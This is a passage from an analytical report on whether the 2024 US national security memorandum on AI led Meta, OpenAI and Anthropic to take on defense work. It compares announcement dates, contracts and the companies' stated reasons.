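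Meta is not known to have taken any public step toward defense work before 24 October comparable to OpenAI's in January or Anthropic's in June. It announced its change of position eleven days after the memorandum was signed. Judging by timing alone, the memorandum could more plausibly have prompted Meta's move than any other company's.

Even in Meta's case, the dates are weak evidence that the memorandum prompted the change. Meta had to line up partners and get legal approval before its announcement, and the eleven days after the memorandum were a short time to do both. Meta's written policy is also an unreliable guide to what the company permits. In August 2026 its developer site still carried the Llama 3 ban on military use, long after Meta had said that defense work with its models was allowed.

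### What the 83 contracts were

In October 2024, ten days before the memorandum was signed, Fortune reported that the Defense Department had 83 active contracts for generative AI (Hays 2024, *The U.S. defense and homeland security departments have paid $700 million*). The article was based on public records of contract awards, and its figure might suggest that the labs were already selling to the Pentagon on a large scale.

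All 83 are "indefinite delivery vehicles", which set the terms for orders an agency may place later. Hays put their potential value at $4 million to $60 million each, but the government owes money only for what it orders. Palantir held a similar agreement for Maven Smart System, a data tool developed from the project that Google's staff had protested. The agreement could be worth $480 million over five years, but the only current order under it was for $70 million.

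Hays named only one holder of the 83 contracts, Scale AI, whose agreement to test AI tools for the Army could be worth up to $15 million. Scale supplies the labs, and its investors included Amazon and Meta. Lazzaro noted that OpenAI was not among the named contractors, though its work might be hidden behind another company's name. The count is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon wanted generative AI before the memorandum, but not that frontier labs were supplying it.

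Other figures show strong demand. Hays found about $670 million in Defense Department AI contracts with nearly 323 companies in the two years after ChatGPT's release, 20% more than in the previous two years. The largest contracts went to ECS, an IT contractor, and to Palantir. Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024), who analyzed hundreds of federal AI contracts for the Brookings Institution, had already found that the department made massive new investments in 2022 and 2023.

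Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, said in November 2023 that most generative AI on offer wasn't mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles, The Intercept reported. A year later the military was still mostly running small projects and tests. These involved models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral, according to people who spoke to Hays for the November article. The article doesn't say when the tests began. If any tests of Llama started before Meta changed its position, either Meta had quietly given permission or someone was ignoring its terms.

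### Were the companies preparing for the memorandum?

All these moves came before Biden signed the memorandum, but most came after he had publicly ordered it, so the companies could have been preparing for it.

The table sets the companies' moves beside what outsiders could have known about the memorandum.

| Date | The memorandum | The companies |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | | DARPA announces the AI Cyber Challenge |
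| 30 October 2023 | Biden orders a draft within 270 days | |
| 10 January 2024 | | OpenAI drops "military and warfare" from its policy |
| March 2024 | Guidance for civilian agencies notes that a national security memorandum is coming | |
| May 2024 | | Microsoft puts GPT-4 in its Top Secret cloud |
| June 2024 | A White House official describes its intended audiences | Anthropic announces its intelligence exceptions |
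| July 2024 | The White House confirms that a draft has gone to Biden | |
| August 2024 | | Microsoft and Palantir announce their classified service; OpenAI and Anthropic agree to government safety testing |
| September 2024 | Press reports describe the contents and name likely partners | AI executives meet White House officials about energy |
| Mid-October 2024 | | Fortune reports OpenAI's Carahsoft partnership and its hire from Palantir |

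The companies' moves don't bunch together after news about the memorandum. This is weak evidence that they weren't responding to it, because there are so few events. Better evidence would be an internal paper, email or statement from the time that cited the coming memorandum as a reason for acting.

An OpenAI spokesperson told FedScoop that the company had explored potential relationships with federal agencies in anticipation of the memorandum. This is the best evidence that the policy process affected a lab before the signing, though it is the company's own account.

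The remark is also thin evidence. FedScoop paraphrased it without giving dates or agencies, so it could refer to a year of planning or a few meetings in September. The spokesperson spoke after the signing, when OpenAI had strong reason to present its government business as a response to the president's wishes. And exploring relationships is a much smaller step than deciding to take defense work, which OpenAI had done by January.

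The DARPA competition that OpenAI gave as its reason for the January change is a better explanation than the memorandum, because it began before Biden ordered one. Work behind Microsoft's classified service also started earlier. Hays reported that it took years of investment in specialized infrastructure to get OpenAI's models approved even for less sensitive Pentagon work. Anthropic didn't mention the memorandum in its June announcement, which proves little by itself, but nothing else links the two.

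From the summer onward, it is more plausible that companies were acting in anticipation of the memorandum. In July a White House spokesperson confirmed that it had gone to Biden and that the public would see an unclassified version, according to FedScoop's *Biden to release AI national security memo*. By September, *Presidential Memo to Outline AI as National Security Risk*, a trade press article, had relayed a Washington Post report that under the memorandum agencies would form partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Any of the five could have responded by approaching a defense contractor. Meta had about a month to do so between those reports and the signing, so it may have acted in anticipation, but no record shows that it did.

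### Did the companies help write it?

The labs may also have influenced the memorandum. If they had asked for it or supplied some of its ideas, their later announcements would partly be a response to their own lobbying.

The AI companies certainly had access to the White House. In the speech presenting the memorandum, Sullivan mentioned meeting lab chief executives and large cloud providers over the previous four years, along with scientists, researchers and civil society groups. In September 2024, he joined the White House chief of staff and the head of the National Economic Council in meeting AI chief executives, chip companies, data center builders and utilities to discuss energy. In December, Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, described that meeting, and the transcript is in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024).

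Buchanan said officials held the energy meeting before the signing "because we knew it was coming", which suggests that the energy task was already in the draft. The executives may still have influenced the details of the memorandum's orders on permits and power plants. The September trade press article said the memorandum was expected to reach Biden only by early October, so officials may still have been revising the version sent in July.

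Buchanan gave one clear example of a company request that ended up in the text. American AI companies kept telling officials that they didn't want 50 sets of standards at home and 193 around the world. Buchanan said the administration had "taken this to heart" and made common international standards an objective of both the 2023 executive order and the memorandum. The companies did have influence here, but over technical standards, which a company could want without wanting military customers.

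The only evidence on defense purchasing is Gavoor's secondhand recollection that parts of the private sector had asked for guidance. Gavoor didn't say whether frontier labs were among them.

Lobbying records don't establish how close the AI companies were to defense work. *AI Lobby Expands* reports that more than 550 organizations lobbied the federal government on AI in the first half of 2024, over 20% more than before, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were among those that increased their lobbying. The figures come from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money. It searched disclosure forms for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", so the figures include lobbying on any AI law or rule. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reports that OpenAI was a client of the law firm DLA Piper, whose AI policy staff included a former chairman of the Senate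 Intelligence Committee. That is a useful connection in Congress, but White House staff ran the drafting of the memorandum.

Cliff Jurkiewicz, an executive at the software company Phenom, complained in *Presidential Memo to Outline AI as National Security Risk* that only the big technology companies had a say in AI policy. He was arguing for legislation and gave no example of a company changing the memorandum.

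Officials described the memorandum as written inside the government. Sullivan thanked colleagues from the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies for producing it. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), officials described a policy process of about a year and didn't mention any drafting by companies, though they would have been unlikely to publicize it. Other officials told CSIS that early Cold War strategy papers such as NSC-68, which recommended a massive arms buildup in 1950, had directly inspired the memorandum.

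The labs' leaders shared the memorandum's outlook. In July 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in the Washington Post for an American-led coalition to keep democracies ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. In October Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposing that democracies use AI to gain military superiority. Altman's article appeared the day before the memorandum's drafting deadline and Amodei's essay about two weeks before the signing, so the drafters probably did not get their central idea from either.

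Both executives may have made the same case in private much earlier. But officials already held a similar view in the fall of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Buchanan recalled in the CSIS interview that Sullivan gave a speech that September calling for as large a lead as possible in fields including computing. In October, the administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

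## What did Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI announce in the six weeks after it, and why?

On the day Biden signed the memorandum, OpenAI published a statement on its approach to national security. The company wrote that the new White House framework "opens up the potential to support more national security work" in the United States and allied countries, in a way that stayed true to its mission. This is the strongest direct evidence that the memorandum drew AI companies into defense work. Neither Meta nor Anthropic wrote anything comparable when it announced its own defense work.

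### What OpenAI thought the memorandum made possible

OpenAI gave examples of what it might do, such as advancing scientific research, improving logistics, speeding up translation and summarizing, and studying ways to reduce civilian harm, but named no customer for any of them. It also agreed with Biden that the country needed more chips, electricity and data centers, which OpenAI needed whether or not it had military customers.

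OpenAI wrote of "more" national security work because it already had some. In the same statement, it described its projects with DARPA, the US Agency for International Development and Los Alamos as current, and said it saw opportunities to work more closely with the national laboratories. It had also spent months building its process for reviewing such work. OpenAI had therefore decided to accept national security customers before it made the statement, though the statement could mark when it felt able to do more for them.

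The most likely reason is reassurance. OpenAI wrote that it needed "clear guardrails and policies around how AI can be used", and the Framework put some limits on the government's use. If managers had been holding back a project because they didn't know what officials would do with the model, a published list of prohibited uses might have persuaded them to go ahead. But OpenAI didn't mention any such project. It is also unclear whether "new framework" meant the companion document with the prohibitions or the whole package released that day.

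OpenAI also had good reason to be polite, because it wanted the government as a customer and as an ally on energy and chips. A company in that position would probably have welcomed almost any memorandum directing agencies to buy frontier models, so the public statement is much weaker evidence than the same statement in an internal email would have been.

### Meta lifts its ban for the United States and some allies

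On 4 November, eleven days after the signing, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, confirmed that the company was making Llama available to US agencies, "including those that are working on defense and national security applications", and to the contractors supporting them (Clegg, 2024, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*).

Anyone could already download Llama for free, so Meta was mostly giving permission to use it for national security work. Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* described the announcement as a shift away from Meta's acceptable use policy, which banned military uses and espionage. Meta made the same exception for national security agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

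Clegg listed fourteen partners that would bring Llama to agencies, among them Amazon, Microsoft, Palantir, Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Scale AI. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI was adapting it for planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities, which is much closer to combat. Amazon and Microsoft would host the models on their secure clouds, and IBM would bring them to agencies' own data centers.

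Clegg wrote that countries using AI for national security had a responsibility to do so ethically and in line with international law. He placed this duty on governments rather than on Meta, and he didn't list any military uses that remained forbidden.

Clegg's reasons were mainly about competition with China, whose developers were investing heavily in their own open models. He argued that a worldwide standard for open-source AI would probably emerge whether or not the United States took part, as had happened with the Linux operating system, and that it should be American. He also appealed to patriotism, writing that Meta owed much of its success to American values and wanted to support the country's security.

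Meta also had a commercial motive, as Meyer (2024) suggested in his headline, *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg told investors that as more people adopted Llama, more improvements would "flow back to all of our products". Defense contractors are large, demanding users, and each one that built on Llama would help make it the standard.

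Clegg never mentioned the memorandum, which the president had signed eleven days earlier with a list of prohibited uses attached. To show that military use of Llama would be responsible, he cited the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a set of principles that the United States and many of its allies had endorsed. His choice suggests that he wasn't thinking mainly about the memorandum, but it doesn't prove that Meta ignored it, because an international declaration suited a post about global standards and allies.

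### Contractors had already built on Llama

On 30 October, six days after the signing and five days before Clegg's post, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was "now" working with the public sector to get Llama adopted across the US government. He didn't mention defense, and he may have meant civilian agencies. But Meta's work with the government had evidently begun before the public announcement.

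The contractors were further along and already had tools that used Llama. Lockheed Martin (2024) announced on 4 November that it had incorporated Llama into LMText Navigator, a tool that processes large amounts of data on the company's own premises. The same day, Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) introduced a version of Llama 3 customized for planning military or intelligence operations, which officials could use only inside controlled government environments.

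Defense Llama gives the clearest evidence on timing. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) reported that Scale had configured and fine-tuned the model "over the last year". Meta released Llama 3 only in April 2024, so work on that particular model can't have taken much more than six months, but most of it must still have come before the memorandum. Dan Tadross, Scale's head of federal delivery, said some users in combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations, could already use the model on certain networks, which DefenseScoop described as classified.

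Scale began the project because ordinary models kept refusing to help. Tadross said that military officers who asked about warfare planning would get answers such as "You should seek a diplomatic solution." Scale therefore trained Llama on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policies. It also trained the model to write in the style of intelligence reports, using examples based on the intelligence community's style guides. In a demonstration, Tadross asked which munition would destroy a hardened structure with the least damage to a nearby civilian building. Defense Llama's answer covered the factors to weigh, while a second commercial model responded with an apology and a refusal.

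Meta's published policy prohibited this kind of use while Scale was building the model. Meta had probably given Scale permission in private, since it was an investor in Scale and named it as a partner on the day of the launch. If so, Meta had relaxed its ban in practice well before it announced the change on 4 November.

Tadross did mention the memorandum, saying that Scale was still looking for ways to support the Pentagon more broadly, "especially as things like the NSM that was just released". Scale was already a defense contractor with a finished product, so the memorandum didn't bring it into defense work, but it may have encouraged Scale to seek more users for that product.

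### An Air Force deal that cited the memorandum

OpenAI's defense news on 4 November attracted less attention. FedScoop reported that the company was entering a limited partnership with the Air Force Research Laboratory. The laboratory was the first part of the Defense Department to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise in a partnership with OpenAI.

The work was modest. The laboratory would use ChatGPT to help staff find internal resources, do basic coding and learn about AI. OpenAI limited this use to unclassified systems and data, and said the work complied with its rules against harming people, destroying property and developing weapons.

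The company's spokesperson began by citing NSM-25's point that the United States couldn't keep its lead in AI unless the government adopted the technology. None of the larger announcements contains a similar statement. Within two weeks of the signing, this lab had a named military customer and had cited the memorandum as part of its justification.

How much this proves depends on when the talks started. A small administrative project on unclassified computers doesn't need the approvals that work on a Secret network does, so the two sides could conceivably have arranged one in eleven days. More likely, they had been talking for some time, since OpenAI had been approaching federal agencies before the memorandum was signed. The spokesperson cited the memorandum to explain why government adoption of AI mattered in general, and didn't claim that it had led to the deal. OpenAI probably used the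 memorandum as a respectable way to present an agreement that was already close to finished.

### Claude enters an accredited network

On 7 November, fourteen days after the signing, Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defense agencies would be able to use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models through Palantir's AI Platform. The agencies would run Claude inside Palantir's IL6 environment using Amazon SageMaker, an AI-hosting service that already had government accreditation.

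The partners described the work in general terms. Claude would process large amounts of data, identify patterns and trends, and help staff review and prepare documents. It would also help officials make better-informed decisions in urgent situations "while preserving their decision-making authorities", which is the closest thing to a limit on use in the announcement. The partners didn't list prohibited uses or mention the exceptions for intelligence agencies that Anthropic had published in June.

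Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in federal court, says that the company's usage policy has always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and that Anthropic worked with the Pentagon to modify other restrictions. The June 2024 exceptions are consistent with this, since they covered foreign intelligence and left the ban on weapons in place. But Anthropic filed the complaint during a dispute over these same limits, and it had an interest in showing that its position had not changed.

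The reasons given in the November announcement were sales points. Kate Earle Jensen, Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, said the company was proud to bring "responsible AI solutions" to classified environments, where they would improve analysis and make departments more efficient. Shyam Sankar of Palantir promised agencies an advantage that businesses already had. He cited an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents, built with Claude and Palantir's platform, to cut part of its underwriting from two weeks to three hours.

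Nobody quoted in the announcement mentioned the memorandum, and unlike Clegg, they didn't mention China either. Palantir and Anthropic's existing work for an insurer is better evidence of why they made the arrangement. That commercial customer already had a working system, so the defense work extended a business relationship that both companies had found useful.

### OpenAI and Anduril take on drones

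The last announcement was the closest to combat. On 4 December, 41 days after the signing, Anduril (2024) announced a "strategic partnership" with OpenAI to improve American defenses against drones. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called it OpenAI's most significant push yet into the defense sector.

Anduril's Lattice software collects data from sensors and other equipment and shows it to military operators. The two companies would explore how OpenAI's models could quickly combine urgent data, reduce the operators' workload and help them better understand what was in the air. They planned to train the models on Anduril's library of data about drone threats. According to Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024), the Pentagon was already experimenting with Lattice in the Pacific and the Middle East.

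The companies didn't disclose financial terms. Defense One suggested that the partnership might be connected with a new $100 million Pentagon contract for Anduril to organize battlefield data. If so, Anduril got the money first and then looked for a model to use in the work. Meta had listed Anduril as a Llama partner a month earlier, so Anduril was evidently not relying on a single lab.

OpenAI's rules still barred users from harming people, destroying property or developing weapons. OpenAI and Anduril said they would focus on detecting, assessing and responding to aerial threats, under "robust oversight" and protocols that emphasized accountability. They didn't explain how this would work in practice. Shooting down a drone destroys property, and an operator may rely on the model's assessment when deciding whether to fire. OpenAI seems to have treated protecting troops as different from attacking,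 although its published rules made no such exception. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) noted that anti-drone systems were only the "initial focus" of a partnership on national security missions.

OpenAI and Anduril cited the race with China as the reason for their partnership. They warned that if the United States ceded ground, it could lose the technological edge on which its security had depended for decades. Sam Altman said that OpenAI supported US-led efforts to make sure the technology "upholds democratic values", and that the partnership would help protect American military personnel. Biden had made similar arguments in the memorandum, but Altman had made them publicly three months earlier, and the announcement with Anduril doesn't mention the memorandum.

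OpenAI's October statement didn't foreshadow this deal either. Its examples of what the memorandum might make possible were translation, logistics and the study of civilian harm. Air defense is a different kind of work, and OpenAI hadn't said that the Framework made it acceptable.

### Objections inside OpenAI

Some of OpenAI's staff objected on the day of the announcement. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarizes internal forum messages that the Washington Post reviewed. Employees asked for more transparency and doubted that OpenAI could restrict the technology to drone defense. They asked how the company would stop Anduril from using it against crewed aircraft.

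They had reason to ask, because the companies' joint announcement had listed "legacy manned platforms" among the aerial threats facing US forces, although it said the project would focus on uncrewed ones. One employee accused OpenAI of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer, and another worried about the company's reputation. Others supported the deal. The Decoder doesn't give the number on either side, so its report doesn't show how widespread the disagreement was.

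OpenAI's leaders replied quickly that the work with Anduril was solely defensive. They argued that democratically elected governments needed access to the best technology because authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless. Some employees answered that the United States also supplies weapons to authoritarian allies. The Decoder added that Anduril was developing autonomous drones capable of lethal attacks, and that defense and offense are hard to distinguish.

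The Framework should have been most useful to OpenAI in this exchange, because its prohibitions and testing requirements gave managers something to show employees who feared misuse. OpenAI had praised the White House documents in October for that sort of reason. As reported, executives relied on the project's defensive purpose and the case for arming democracies, though they may have mentioned the Framework in messages that the Post didn't quote. But the Framework leaves the employees' main worry, autonomous weapons, to an existing Pentagon directive, and it would have been a poor answer to someone asking about Anduril's other products.

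### Could any of the deals have begun after the signing?

The table compares the four agreements that the labs announced.

| Date | Days after signing | What the lab supplied | Route to military users | Limits stated at the time | Memorandum cited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November | 11 | Meta: permission to use Llama | Fourteen contractors, cloud providers and software companies | Responsible use under international law | No |
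| 4 November | 11 | OpenAI: ChatGPT Enterprise | Partnership with the Air Force Research Laboratory | Unclassified administrative work; no harm to people, destruction of property or weapons development | Yes |
| 7 November | 14 | Anthropic: Claude 3 and 3.5 | Palantir's platform on Amazon's cloud | Officials keep their authority to decide | No |
| 4 December | 41 | OpenAI: models for drone defense | Anduril's Lattice software | Defense against aerial threats, with oversight | No |

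Three of the four announcements came before 23 November, the deadline for setting up the working group on buying AI, and the Anduril deal came only eleven days after it. So none of them can have resulted from the procurement reforms Biden ordered.

Meta almost certainly did not start its defense work in response to the memorandum, although a company could still have reacted by opening talks on 24 October. By 4 November, Scale had built and fielded a military version of Llama, and Lockheed had put Llama into one of its tools. Meta's lawyers might have rewritten the company's policy in those eleven days, but the contractors could hardly have done their work in the same time.

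Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon said on 7 November that Claude had become available in Palantir's platform on Amazon's cloud "earlier this month", which means 8 to 14 days after Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October. They didn't claim that it had been running there before the signing. If they had started from nothing on 24 October, they would have had to agree terms, connect the model to Palantir's software, check it for use on a network holding secret information and switch it on, all within two weeks.

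Microsoft's experience gives some idea of how long such work can take. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that the company spent 18 months preparing its isolated GPT-4 service for intelligence agencies. William Chappell, who led the project, said his team wasn't sure how to do it when they started in 2022. They overhauled an existing supercomputer in Iowa. The service went live in May 2024, but the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it.

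Claude's route should have been much shorter than Microsoft's. Microsoft was preparing the first such service, for Top Secret data, while Palantir already had an environment accredited for Secret data and had worked with Claude for a commercial customer. The job might have taken a few months, or perhaps only several weeks. It is hard to believe that the three companies negotiated the deal and finished the work in two weeks. They almost certainly began before the memorandum was signed, though nothing they published gives the start date.

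OpenAI's deal with Anduril is the only one of the three main announcements that could plausibly have started after the memorandum. Six weeks is long enough for two companies to agree to explore an idea, and they announced only plans for a product, which didn't require accreditation. But they may well have been talking before the memorandum. Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI had been trying to expand its national security partnerships "in recent months", and Lazzaro had described OpenAI's approaches to the military a week before the memorandum was signed. The memorandum might have persuaded OpenAI to accept a project so close to the battlefield, but neither company has said so.

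### Why the dates are weak evidence

In December, Sherwood News' *OpenAI strikes deal with Anduril to bring its AI to the battlefield* said that AI companies had been "tripping over each other" to announce military work since the Biden administration gave the "all clear", implying that the memorandum had set off a rush.

However, the administration hadn't previously told the companies to stay away. The Pentagon had set up a task force on generative AI in August 2023, and the CIA launched a service like ChatGPT for unclassified work that year. In April 2024 Sheetal Patel, a senior CIA official, told a security conference that she wanted the United States to win the race to get generative AI "onto intelligence data", according to Manson. Companies had heard for months that the government wanted their models. The companies themselves had banned military use, and OpenAI and Anthropic had relaxed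 their bans before October.

The order of events also does little to show which cause mattered, because so much else happened in the same few weeks. Reuters reported on Chinese military researchers' use of Llama only days before Meta's announcement, and Trump won the presidential election between Meta's announcement and Anthropic's. The labs were also watching each other. Once Meta had publicly accepted military users, its competitors had less to fear from doing the same and some reason to worry about being late. The announcements could therefore have clustered even if only Meta had responded to an outside event, which might not have been the memorandum.

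Still, after taking a visible step toward national security work every month or two between January and mid-October 2024, the labs and their partners announced four agreements in 41 days. Companies' freedom to choose when to publish an agreement, even if it took months to negotiate, may help explain the clustering. Clegg wrote that Meta was pleased to "confirm" Llama's availability, which fits the fact that contractors had already been doing this work for some time.

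Late October and early November were a good time for companies to announce defense work. The president had just told the national security agencies to adopt frontier models, and reporters were already writing about the subject. A company that had kept quiet about its defense work for fear of criticism could now present it as something the country had asked for. OpenAI presented its Air Force project this way, which is reasonable evidence that the memorandum affected how OpenAI announced its defense work, and perhaps when.

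The same explanation is possible for Meta and Anthropic, but there's less evidence for it. If they had timed their announcements to take advantage of the memorandum, they would have had an obvious reason to mention it, and neither did. The omission is the strongest evidence against this explanation in Meta's case, because Meta made its announcement while Biden's party still had a chance of keeping the White House, and it cited a different official document. The omission is weaker evidence in Anthropic's case, and weaker still in the announcement by OpenAI and Anduril, because Trump had won by then and a company hoping to sell to his Pentagon had little to gain from praising one of Biden's directives.

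## What else could have drawn the companies in?

Meta and Anthropic had almost certainly begun their defense work before Biden signed the memorandum, and neither company mentioned the memorandum when announcing that work. Other causes must explain most of what they did, and probably much of what OpenAI did. The table lists six possible causes and, for each, what we would expect to see if it had drawn the companies in.

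| Possible cause | Who should have moved | When | Likely public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| News that Chinese military researchers had used Llama | Meta alone | Around 1 November 2024 | Open models should serve the United States too |
| Trump's election | Any lab that wanted the new government's favor | After 5 November 2024 | Aims that Trump shared |
| Revenue and the cost of computing | Labs under pressure to show returns | Gradually, from 2023 | Public service rather than money |
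| Fear of being left behind | Every lab except the first | Soon after a rival's move | Probably none |
| Demand from defense technology firms | Labs with strong models, working through contractors | When a contractor's product needed a model | Better tools for military users |
| Concern about China | Labs and officials alike | Gradually, from about 2022 | Democracies must stay ahead |

### The Chinese military and Llama

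On 1 November 2024, Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that six Chinese researchers had built a military tool, ChatBIT, on an early version of Llama. The researchers came from three institutions, two of which belong to the Chinese army's leading research body. In a paper dated June, they said they had tuned the model to answer questions on military subjects and hoped to extend it from intelligence analysis to strategic planning and command decisions.

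The tool may not have been important. The researchers had added only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, which a Meta research executive called "a drop in the ocean", and they didn't say whether anyone was using the tool. But the article was awkward for Meta. Molly Montgomery, the company's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of Llama by the Chinese army was unauthorized and broke Meta's acceptable use policy, which at the time also barred use by the American military.

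The article also appeared during an argument in Washington over whether companies should release such models publicly, so Meta had good reason to show that open models could help the American military. Clegg did so three days later, arguing that American open models had to win out over Chinese ones. He didn't mention the article, but his argument was a fairly direct response to it.

Reuters had questioned Meta before publishing, so the company had more than three days' warning, though probably not months. Zuckerberg's earnings-call remark about government use of Llama and Scale AI's military version of the model both came before the article, so the article can't have started Meta's defense work. But it may well have led Meta to announce that work sooner, and it explains the date and content of Clegg's post better than the memorandum does.

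Meta was also trying to win an argument about what "open source" means. Meyer's article in Fortune (2024) pointed out that the Open Source Initiative, which coined the term, had just published a definition of open-source AI that excluded Llama. Clegg used "open source" thirteen times in his post. If the American government treated Llama as the country's open-source standard, Meta could worry less about the Initiative's definition.

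None of this helps to explain Anthropic's or OpenAI's move into defense work. They sold access to their leading models rather than releasing them for anyone to download, so they had no need to respond to the article.

### Trump's election

Meta and OpenAI made their 4 November announcements the day before the vote, so neither was reacting to the result. They could have waited a couple of days to learn who had won, even if their executives may have expected it to be Trump. Anthropic and Palantir followed on 7 November, when Claude was already available in Palantir's secret environment. Only OpenAI's deal with Anduril, announced 29 days after the election, came late enough for Trump's victory to have affected the decision itself.

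Investors did think the election mattered. Erica Brescia of the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures told Hays that the "changing political landscape" had made defense more attractive to companies that could cope with slow sales and complicated installations. Trump had surrounded himself with hawkish technology investors and executives, most notably Elon Musk. Musk's job was to cut federal spending, but few people expected deep cuts at the Pentagon, least of all in AI.

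The election result gave the labs reason to continue defense work and to talk about it more openly. It can't explain the policy changes that OpenAI made in January and Anthropic made in June, when nobody knew who would win.

### Revenue and the cost of computing

By late 2024, Hays reported, developing and running generative AI had cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars, and companies were under pressure to show a return. Pentagon contracts are hard to win, but Brescia said they could bring in substantial sums for years. "Once you get in, you want to expand," a former Pentagon official told Hays. The official said that some companies tried to avoid work connected with attacks, but that their reservations could fade when millions or billions of dollars became available.

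The financial pressure built up gradually, which fits the companies' step-by-step changes over 2024 better than the rush of announcements that autumn. The companies didn't give money as a reason, but they would be unlikely to say so even if it were one.

In the short run, though, defense work looked like a poor way to pay for computing. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center study (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), puts Palantir's defense revenue at $903 million in fiscal year 2025, fourteen years after it first passed $10 million. Palantir is one of the sector's great successes, and a lab that matched its defense revenue would still have earned little compared with costs on the scale Hays described.

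The indirect rewards may have mattered more. Gadjo Sevilla, an analyst at the research firm eMarketer, told GZERO Media that AI companies were more likely to win other contracts once customers saw their products as "defense-grade". An AI executive told Hays that most AI products were "not that useful yet", but thought large-scale government use could improve them faster. The labs' backers also stood to gain. Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, held tens of billions of dollars in government contracts and could add Claude to what it sold. Microsoft was in a similar position with OpenAI's models.

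A company that expects defense to become a good market can also benefit from loosening its rules before it has a customer. Shoker, in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, argues that the labs keep these policies vague, and change them often, to preserve their leaders' "optionality". The essay dates the end of OpenAI's complete ban to 2024 and doesn't mention the memorandum. Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on its military policies, but the essay draws only on public reporting, so it isn't an inside account of why OpenAI's managers lifted the ban.

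### Fear of being left behind

One AI executive told Hays that the labs' sudden interest in the Pentagon was "a massive land grab". On this account, each company pursued defense work because it thought the others would otherwise take the customers.

Anthropic's announcement came three days after Meta's. In that time Anthropic could have revised a press release, but it could not have put Claude on a secret network. Rivalry is a more plausible explanation over the whole year, since both companies had time to respond to their rivals' earlier steps, though neither said that it had.

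The companies also knew that refusing defense work might achieve little. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) reports that Google let its Project Maven contract lapse after its employees protested in 2018, but that Palantir, Anduril and Amazon were among the companies that carried on, and that the military later made Maven a permanent program. Google ended its ban on using its AI for weapons in 2025, after both its rivals' announcements and Trump's election, so either could explain its decision.

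Rivals also made defense work more respectable, which would have mattered a lot if companies had stayed away mainly to protect their reputations. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), a study of why such firms hesitate, describes how Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, urged colleagues before the Maven protests to be careful when speaking about military uses. The study attributes her caution to the sensitivity of the subject rather than to an ethical objection.

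By 2024 companies had less to fear from critics. An investor told Hays that attitudes began to shift in about 2022, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published an essay presenting defense startups as working in the national interest. Hays added that widespread layoffs had made technology workers less willing to protest. When some of OpenAI's employees objected to the Anduril deal, their managers defended it and went ahead. Biden's memorandum may have made defense work even more respectable, but it came late in this process.

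### Contractors that needed better models

Palantir and Anduril already had military customers and could add the labs' models to their software. If the two contractors' need for models led to the deals, we would expect the labs to have entered defense through them, and each contractor to have been willing to use models from more than one lab.

That is largely what happened. Palantir had lined up models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic by early November, and Anduril had partnered with both Meta and OpenAI by December. Only the small Air Force project went directly from a lab to a military customer.

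The contractors had practical reasons to want these models for their products. According to Toh and Ayoub, Palantir's Foundry software combines a customer's scattered data, and its Gotham software helps military users identify targets and decide which forces to send. A language model could let an officer query that data in ordinary English. Anduril won work in 2024 on two large Pentagon programs for autonomous aircraft and cheap drones, and its Lattice software had more and more sensor data to process.

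Scale AI's experience suggests that military users had been asking for tools like Defense Llama. Scale AI's Dan Tadross told DefenseScoop that the tool came partly out of experiments with combatant commands and the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. Tadross, a Marine reservist, remembered headquarters where information passed through many people before it reached a commander. He expected Defense Llama to let fewer people search more data and decide faster.

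Contractors' demand for the models explains the form of the deals better than any other cause, but it explains less well why the labs agreed. Contractors couldn't use a model for military work if its maker banned it, so the labs first had to change their rules or at least make private exceptions. The contractors wanted the models because the Pentagon was buying software from the contractors. Government demand may therefore have influenced the labs through Palantir and Anduril long before any order in the memorandum could have.

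### China and the war in Ukraine

Concern about China could have produced both the memorandum and the companies' moves into defense work. If officials and executives shared that concern, Biden would have told agencies to adopt frontier models at about the time the labs began supplying them, even if neither side had influenced the other. That timing would make the memorandum look like the cause of the companies' moves.

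The reasons that Meta, OpenAI and Anduril gave in public fit this well, though Anthropic and Palantir didn't mention China in their announcement.

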